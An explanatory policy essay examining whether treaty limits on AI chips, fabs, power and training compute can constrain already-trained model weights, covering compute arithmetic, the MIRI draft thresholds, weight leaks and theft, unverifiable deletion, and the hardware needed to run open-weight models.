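# Trained AI models that limits on chips, fabs and power cannot recall

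## Input limits and trained models

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most would limit what goes into an AI model: the computation used to make it, the specialised chips that do the computing, or the factories ("fabs") that produce the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, gives the usual reason, which is that computing hardware is a physical resource from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find it, count it and prevent someone from getting it.

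A finished model is harder to control through input limits (caps on chips, fabs, power or training computation) because it is a file. Whoever holds the file can copy it, run it, train it further, or use it to teach a cheaper model. Many such files already exist, so even a treaty signed tomorrow would come too late to prevent their creation. What input limits can do about them depends on the resources those four activities require.

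### From power and chips to a file

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such treaties could be enforced in practice, lists the few companies at the start of the AI chip supply chain: ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The size of a mixed collection of finished chips is commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", after NVIDIA's H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

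A developer uses these chips to set the model's weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers that determine what the model does. The weights start out random. During a training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and the chips adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continues for trillions of tokens. The first large run is called pre-training. It is followed by post-training, which includes fine-tuning, or more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. The developer then saves the weights and uses the chips for other work.

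Running the saved model to get outputs is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep the weights and sell only the outputs (closed models). In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A derived model is one made by distillation or by further training of an existing model.

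Most of the proposed limits act before a trained model is saved. Production quotas and export controls determine how many chips exist and who has them. Chip registries and inspections show where the chips are. A cap on training computation stops a run partway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "pause button" for large training runs and recommends its measures because they act before the system is finished.

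One measure, "model locking", applies to the weights themselves. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips can decrypt and run the trained model. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that this still needs one to five years of research. Because the encryption has to be in place during training, it would not restrict the use of weights already saved unencrypted.

None of the numerical thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals is in megawatts. They instead list power as a means of detection, since a large site has a large and steady load. A hard cap on power would presumably act much like a cap on chips, by limiting how many can run at once.

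### What training and running cost

The unit for computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. FLOP measures a total, like litres of water, while FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres per second. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Two rules of thumb, both standard in the field, convert the size of a model into FLOP:

- training costs about 6 × parameters × training tokens;
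- inference costs about 2 × active parameters for each token.

The 2 comes from the fact that each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs that same forward pass, and then a backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights, which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six. "Active" parameters matter because many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, and for those models the active count goes into the training formula as well. (Both rules leave out some costs, such as the extra work that very long inputs demand, so they are good for orders of magnitude and not much finer than that.)

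A hypothetical model has 400 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference takes 2 × 40 billion, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer takes 8 × 10^13 FLOP. Training therefore uses as much compute as running the model for 45 trillion tokens. These estimates assume 6 FLOP per active weight for each training token and 2 for each inference token, so any model must process three times as many tokens as it trained on before running it has used as much compute as training it.

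The developer pays for training once. Anyone who later obtains a copy of the model file pays only for inference, because the training is already done. This is the main reason to doubt that input limits can constrain existing models.

Running a model still takes a lot of compute at scale. A service that handled 100 billion tokens a day with the invented model would use as much compute in 450 days as training did. The model also needs memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the file takes up 800 gigabytes, and chips that serve the model at full speed need to hold all of it, including the nine-tenths of the weights that are idle for any given token. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file to 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight.

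### What the proposals would cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit the total operations spent on a training run, from hardware caps, which limit the capacity of the machines. A FLOP cap on training does not affect a model that has already been trained, but a hardware cap applies to any use of the chips, including inference.

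Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that would start regulating AI training at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Laws have tended to set higher thresholds and demand less. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" but does not ban them.

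Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical limits. Two are the pause-button paper and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The third is *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre's essay against building superintelligence. The fourth and strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk.

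| Proposal | Training banned above | Training reported, licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Hardware reported, licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
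| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The 10^25 entry needs a caveat. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that number as an example of an initial ceiling from other regulatory proposals, one whose crossing would bring closer scrutiny. It is Koopmanschap and Barten who enter it as a strict limit. (Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the reading has some authority.)

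Two of the proposals cap computing speed, so they also restrict inference, but only very lightly. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would let the hypothetical model process more than a billion tokens a second. He chose that limit to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and his training cap of 10^27 FLOP was more compute than had been used to train any model at the time of writing.

The MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the compute used to train some existing open-weight models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10^24 for its successor DeepSeek-R1, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The ban would make it illegal to train any of them again from scratch, but everyone who had downloaded them would still have the files.

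### The numbers of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition with its own technical body, and it sorts training runs by size. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which includes any training of a model that predates the agreement. FLOP are counted as the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so using low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the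 count.

The website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for such a ban, has a version of the training article with the same three numbers but a more lenient procedure. If the treaty body does not respond within 30 days, that counts as approval.

The draft's main ban is deliberately set slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year, so a cap that looks strict at signing will soon allow stronger models. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well.

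Hardware crosses the threshold when it forms a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

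A cluster above the threshold is legal, but it must be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days of the treaty's start. The owner can keep running existing models there, which Scher and colleagues want to allow. They chose to control training because controls on inference would be more invasive, but they say this works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that is catastrophic just to run.

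The hardware line and the training limits are related by how long the chips run. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their peak speed, which gives 16 H100s about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The middle row below uses this speed.

| Limit in the MIRI draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | about 73 days |
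| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 2 years |

So a small, unmonitored cluster could pass the monitoring level in about a week but would need two years to reach the main ban. Inference is another matter. The invented model fits in 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the same 16 chips could run it from the first day, at up to 200,000 tokens a second on paper. (Real rates are far lower, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.)

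It is doubtful that inspectors could enforce the 16-chip threshold, as the draft acknowledges. It rates sites with 10,000 chips as probably fairly easy to find, is uncertain about sites with 1,000, and expects real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from satellite evidence. They find that detection works well above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, while a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the smallest clusters the draft covers are far smaller than those outsiders can reliably find.

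### Two forms of the claim

People who doubt input limits may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that limits on chips, fabs, power and training computation can do nothing about a model whose weights already exist. The weak claim is that these limits cannot remove an existing model but can restrict how much people use it and how far they improve it.

Besides cheap copying, the strong form requires running, distillation and further training to be so cheap that no limit states could enforce would make a difference to any of them. One clear exception would disprove it. The strong form is easy to believe if one thinks mainly about copying. Aguirre, who favours hardware limits, grants that software costs almost nothing to reproduce and easily spreads and crosses borders, and that a capability is very hard to roll back once it has proliferated.

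A strict limit on new chip production is at least one plausible exception. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so such a limit would eventually reduce the total amount of inference the world could do with all models, including old ones. The MIRI draft would permit loose production limits that leave room to replace ageing chips. On openly released models, it takes a position close to the weak form, that stopping people from using the weights is infeasible but stopping large modifications through post-training is feasible.

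The weak form has its own problem because "restrict" is vague. A chip limit that kept a company from serving 100 million customers would seriously restrict that company, but it might not affect a group running a downloaded model on two servers. Which case matters more depends on whether the danger comes from mass use of a model or from a few people running it privately.

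## Why copied weights cannot be recalled

Copying is the cheapest thing anyone can do with a model file, and limits on chips and power barely affect it. The cost depends on the size of the file, which follows from the number of weights and the number of bits that store each one:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. The formula uses all the parameters and not just the active ones.

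### The size of two large models

The French developer Mistral (2026) lists its open-weight model Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. The model card *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists that model at 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

| Model | Parameters | File at 16 bits | File at 8 bits | File at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
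| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 terabytes | 1.05 terabytes | 0.53 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 2.8 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |

Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight. Hugging Face, the website where most developers post open weights, lists Moonshot AI's files at 1.56 terabytes, with the weights split into 96 parts. This is about a tenth more than the formula gives. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, or a quarter of a bit per weight, and brings the total to 1.49 terabytes. The rest is presumably a few parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the smaller files contain the real model, not a degraded version.

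Ordinary hard drives sold for roughly $15 to $25 per terabyte in 2025, so storing Kimi K3 cost about $25 to $40. Storage prices have risen since, but even at four times the price, a copy would cost less than a thousandth of the $500,000 that 16 H100 chips cost in 2025. Sending the file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. A person needs AI chips to run the model but not to store or send it, and can keep a copy for years without running it.

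### How copies leave a developer

Most copies in circulation exist because the developer wanted them to. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview in early October 2026 without releasing the weights, then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning. On 29 October it published the improved weights on Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral advertises the release as giving organisations "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". A customer with its own copy does not depend on the supplier's goodwill or on the supplier's government. Much of the model's appeal to these customers is that nobody can take it back.

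Copies multiply quickly after a release. Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July 2026. The same day, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Under the licence, a company that sells access to models and has taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot can take such a company to court if it breaks this rule, but has no comparable way to enforce the licence against someone who downloads the weights without telling anyone.

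Weights can leak when a developer shares them with a limited group. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters (130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter), and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People then shared them over BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others. Meta's takedown requests removed particular pages but not the copies on people's own drives. In January 2024 an employee at one of Mistral's early customers leaked a quantized copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark, which can help show who leaked a file but does not recall it.

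Theft is harder to observe than either of these, because a thief takes a copy and leaves the original, so the owner may never notice. Large file sizes help the defender somewhat. If a thief has to limit outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second to avoid attention, copying out Kimi K3 takes two weeks.

### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It also defines the usual scale for weight security, which has five levels. Each level is a standard for stopping a particular class of attacker.

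| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Days of work, $1,000 |
| SL2 | One skilled professional looking for easy targets | Weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state in its routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state that makes the theft a top priority | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion |

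Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

Developers publicly claim much less than that. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard with the model Claude Opus 4. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who already have lasting access to the systems that process weights. It is therefore close to SL3 but doesn't fully meet it. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which helps because the files are large. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it still treated much stronger security as a research goal. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its 2025 safety framework recommends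 levels, which is weaker than claiming to have met them: SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

If these descriptions are accurate, a leading closed model is probably safe from ordinary criminals, but the drafters of a treaty could not assume it is safe from a determined state.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

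If a treaty required a developer to destroy a model, inspectors could watch technicians overwrite or shred the drives. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a way to verify erasure remotely on small devices with a known amount of memory. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and asks for a checksum that depends on all of the data. A device that answers correctly must have stored the random data, so it has no room left for whatever it held before.

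Both procedures establish that one copy is gone, but verifying the treaty requires showing that no copy remains anywhere. No test of a particular drive can show that, because someone may have copied the file before the inspectors came.

This problem is smaller for chips, because inspectors can compare the number they find with the number the factories made. If production records show a million processors and inspectors locate 990,000, they know that 10,000 are missing. Copies of a file have no such production total, because making one uses up nothing scarce and need not leave a record.

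Searches cannot reliably find hidden copies either. An encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key, so an inspector could examine the right drive and not recognise what it holds. Websites can detect exact copies by comparing checksums, but changing the weights slightly, or storing them with a different number of bits per weight, changes the checksum and leaves the model's abilities much the same.

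Indirect evidence is sometimes quite good. A developer may have years of access logs showing who touched the weights and how much data left the building. Employees can report a hidden backup. If someone sells access to a forbidden model, investigators can compare its answers with those of the original, but this only finds copies in use. Logs are convincing only if the developer was already keeping them properly and guarding the weights securely before anyone thought of deletion. A developer that takes security seriously only once the treaty is signed can say very little about where its weights went before then.

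### One holder, a few holders, or everyone

How far recall is possible depends mainly on how many parties have the weights.

A single developer with a closed model has many copies of it, on the servers that run it for users and in backups, sometimes in a cloud company's data centres. The developer knows where these copies are, so it can shut off public access within hours, erase the files, and offer its logs as evidence. This is the closest anyone can get to a recall, and it is possible only because nobody else was supposed to have the file. Somebody may still have stolen a copy, or the developer may have kept one.

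Recall is harder when several firms or states hold the weights, whether through licensing, partnership or theft. Each must delete its own copies and trust that the others have deleted theirs. If one suspects a rival of keeping a copy, it has a reason to keep one too. A state that stole the weights also has to admit the theft before joining an agreement to delete them.

The chance that every copy of a model is destroyed falls as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder has a 95% chance of destroying all its copies, independently of the rest. With one holder, the chance that the model is gone is 95%. With ten, it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If ten thousand people have downloaded a published model and each is 99.9% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 22,000. The independence assumption is crude. Holders who can inspect each other may do better than this, and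 mutual suspicion could make them do worse, but the difference hardly matters for a published model.

Taking a published model off Hugging Face would still make it less convenient to get. Governments could also order commercial hosts to stop serving the model, since hosts such as the seven that offered Kimi K3 on its first day are companies with addresses and customers. Both measures fit the weak form of the claim about input limits, that the model survives but fewer people use it.

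Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses the ability to correct the copies people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or ban an account immediately. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that figure applies to the model as released. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. If Mistral finds a dangerous flaw in Large 4, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

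A model can move from one holder to several and then to everyone. It does not move back.

### How much capability is already in the open

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

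For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The time between those two dates is that day's lag, and Epoch's estimate is the average of these lags.

The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch randomly redraws the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of these redraws, which is a generous test. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and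 its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models, so outsiders cannot test and score them.

Individual scores illustrate the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 at 153.5. The order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. But a model that roughly matches the state of the art in August 2025 is now free to download, and the MIRI draft used that state of the art as the reference point for its training ban. Epoch also estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model from April 2026, took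 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost ten times what that ban would allow.

Open-weight models may lag closed models by a different amount in cyberattack skills than in general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder, the tests included individual cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks, and AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

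AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed, while Epoch, which averages over many abilities, found that the gap widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. These findings are compatible because they cover different sets of abilities and different periods. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months. Together, the estimates support a lag of four to eight months, and the known biases in Epoch's method are a reason to lean towards the upper half of that range.

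Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are both newer than these estimates, and most figures for them so far come from their makers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI reports 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 83.4 for GPT-5.5, which came out three months before the Kimi K3 weights. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Moonshot ran Kimi K3 with its own software and used the best published result for GPT-5.5. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Kimi K3 scores 23.4 and GPT-5.5 scores 27.1. Mistral reports that graders comparing code from pairs of models in a blind test preferred Large 4 to each of the three leading open-weight models it faced, but chose Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time. That preference rate can't be converted into a lag in months, but it suggests that the best closed models are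 still substantially ahead.

### The danger levels of closed models

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its closed model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

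If AISI's cyber lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with cyber abilities similar to Astra's would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because AISI measured the lag on past models, which were weaker than Astra. A developer that trained such a model might also decide not to publish it, or its government might forbid publication.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within a year, anyone could download a model with higher general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores eight points above Claude Opus 4's 143.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The ECI does not measure skill with weapons, and Kimi K2.6 may well be weaker there than its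 overall score suggests. But if it is not, Moonshot cannot withdraw the weights.

Unlike Kimi K2.6, Astra can still be withdrawn, as long as OpenAI alone holds the weights. An open-weight equivalent would need a new training run or a great deal of further training on an existing model. Limits on chips, fabs and power can still constrain that training before there are weights to copy.

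## What hardware an existing model needs to run

To run Kimi K3, someone who has copied it to a hard drive also needs a machine that can hold the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic with them. The main reply to the strong claim about input limits is therefore that governments may be able to keep people who have the file short of chips, even though they cannot recall the file itself. How much that achieves depends on how many chips each use requires, and a single user needs far fewer than the size of AI companies' data centres would suggest.

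### Memory and arithmetic

A model needs enough memory for all its weights, but the arithmetic for each token depends only on the active ones. Almost every layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 small networks, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. Two more experts work on every token. Moonshot AI reports that each token uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, so it takes about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic it would take if every weight were used. This design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

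Quantization saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a few levels (16 levels at 4 bits per weight). Mistral AI's model card *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives an example. At 8 bits, the 675 billion weights of this older model take 675 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server with eight H100s. For that version, Mistral lists servers with H200 or B200 chips, which have more memory. At 4 bits, the weights take about 340 gigabytes, and one H100 server is enough.

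Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces performance only slightly. The card for the smaller version, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, reports performance similar to that of the 8-bit weights, but with a drop on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens. That drop would matter for an agent working through a large body of code, but hardly at all for short questions.

### What fits in 1,280 gigabytes

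The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory without monitoring. Mistral Large 4 fits easily within those limits, but Kimi K3 in its published form does not.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Memory left out of 1,280 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 | 1,050 gigabytes | 230 gigabytes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 | 525 gigabytes | 755 gigabytes |
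| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 gigabytes | does not fit |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5 | about 875 gigabytes | about 405 gigabytes |

Real files are a little larger than this, but the 525 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4 still seem about the right size for a single server with eight H100s. *Kimi K2.6*, an analysis by the cloud company ThakiCloud, also lists eight H100s as the requirement for a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits.

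The last row of the table describes an existing file, QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*. In this unofficial version, the experts' weights take 2, 3 or 4 bits each, averaging just under 2.5. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to tolerate 4 bits and no fewer, so some loss of quality is likely. But because QuantTrio has already compressed the model further, a treaty could not safely rely on Kimi K3 being too big for a small cluster.

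Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to stop people from splitting an illegal training run across many small clusters, and its effect on which models fit is incidental. The limit appears to cover only memory attached to AI chips. A user who accepts slower output can keep most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, and ThakiCloud mentions software that runs compressed versions of Kimi K2.6 on consumer graphics cards this way.

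The small number of active weights makes this more practical than it sounds. Running Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits means reading about 26 gigabytes of weights for each token. A good server processor reads memory at around 500 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 19 tokens a second. The same calculation gives about 10 for Kimi K3. Both are faster than most people read, though real speeds would be lower and a long prompt would take a long time to process. So even the model that fails the 1,280-gigabyte test is practical for one user asking short questions.

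### How many people 16 chips can serve

If arithmetic were the only constraint, the speed of a cluster would be:

tokens per second = chips × peak speed × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It tends to be low when a model is generating text, so 20% is a reasonable assumption. With Mistral Large 4's 52 billion active parameters, 16 H100s would give:

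16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

That figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic and chips that do not have to wait for memory, but in practice they often do. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so 16 of them read about 54 terabytes a second. When many people use the model at once, their requests together use nearly every expert, so the chips must read all 525 gigabytes of weights to generate one more token for each request. This takes about 10 milliseconds, so the chips can do it 100 times a second, and the owner needs at least 300 simultaneous requests to reach 30,000 tokens a second. With a single request, most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

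Each request also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written and reuses them for each new token. For a conventional design, Epoch AI puts this context memory at about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 16 gigabytes for 20,000. Newer designs can need much less. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a summary whose size does not grow with the length of the text.

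The following estimates for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits use the 755 gigabytes left after loading the weights. They assume full memory speed. The 0.7-gigabyte row is a hypothetical compact design. The last column assumes each person uses 50,000 tokens a day, or fifty answers of a thousand tokens, spread evenly around the clock.

| Context memory per request | Requests at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | People served |
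|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | 46 | 42 | 1,900 | 3,300 |
| 7 gigabytes | 106 | 42 | 4,500 | 7,800 |
| 0.7 gigabytes | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 52,000 |

An agent that writes continuously counts as one request, so the same 16 chips could run between 46 and 1,000 agents. The real number would be lower, because agents read a lot (files, web pages, program output), and reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one.

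A large data centre can reach the top of this range. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its servers, with eight H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), generated an average of about 14,800 tokens a second while serving a model with 37 billion active parameters. Two such servers would generate almost 30,000. But DeepSeek spread each copy of the model over 144 chips to get that efficiency, which an unmonitored owner could not do. QuantTrio reports much lower speeds for its compressed Kimi K3, at 57 tokens a second for one request and 800 to 900 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Kimi K3 has twice as many active weights as Mistral Large 4, so the two models' speeds are not directly comparable, but a small group should probably expect results nearer the bottom of the table.

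That is still a lot of work for machines that cost about $500,000 in 2025. They draw roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, which in total is about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars. No plausible limit on electricity would be low enough to affect them.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

Most individuals cannot afford half a million dollars and would have to use a smaller model. Epoch AI last estimated in August 2025 how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the best model in the world. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch calculated that, after allowing for context memory and other overheads, the card could hold a model with up to 40 billion 4-bit weights.

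Epoch fitted one trend line to the best small open-weight models over time and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the average lag between them. The small open models trailed by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and by a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, they trailed by 12.4 months.

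These figures probably overstate the small models' abilities, since tuning for public benchmarks affects their scores too, and Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models of all sizes on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. If small models lose a similar amount on private tests, models that run on a gaming card truly lag by about a year, perhaps more. Epoch also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer.

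More recent evidence for home hardware is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, ran a small test in which a model has to complete a programming task as an agent. The three local models from four months earlier all scored 0%. Two new ones, Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (35 billion), scored 90%, while the closed models he tried scored 80 to 100%. This is one person's test of one kind of task, and some of the closed models were not the newest. The jump from 0% to 90% is still informative, because an agent must be able to finish a task to be useful.

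Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024 that model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index, and by May 2026 a model with only 27 billion weights scored 46. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which takes the index too literally, since a score of 40 doesn't necessarily mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The improvement matters for a chip limit because the laptop stayed the same throughout.

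The price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Part of the fall comes from better chips, and a chip limit would slow that part. Another part comes from better algorithms, which make the chips people already own more useful.

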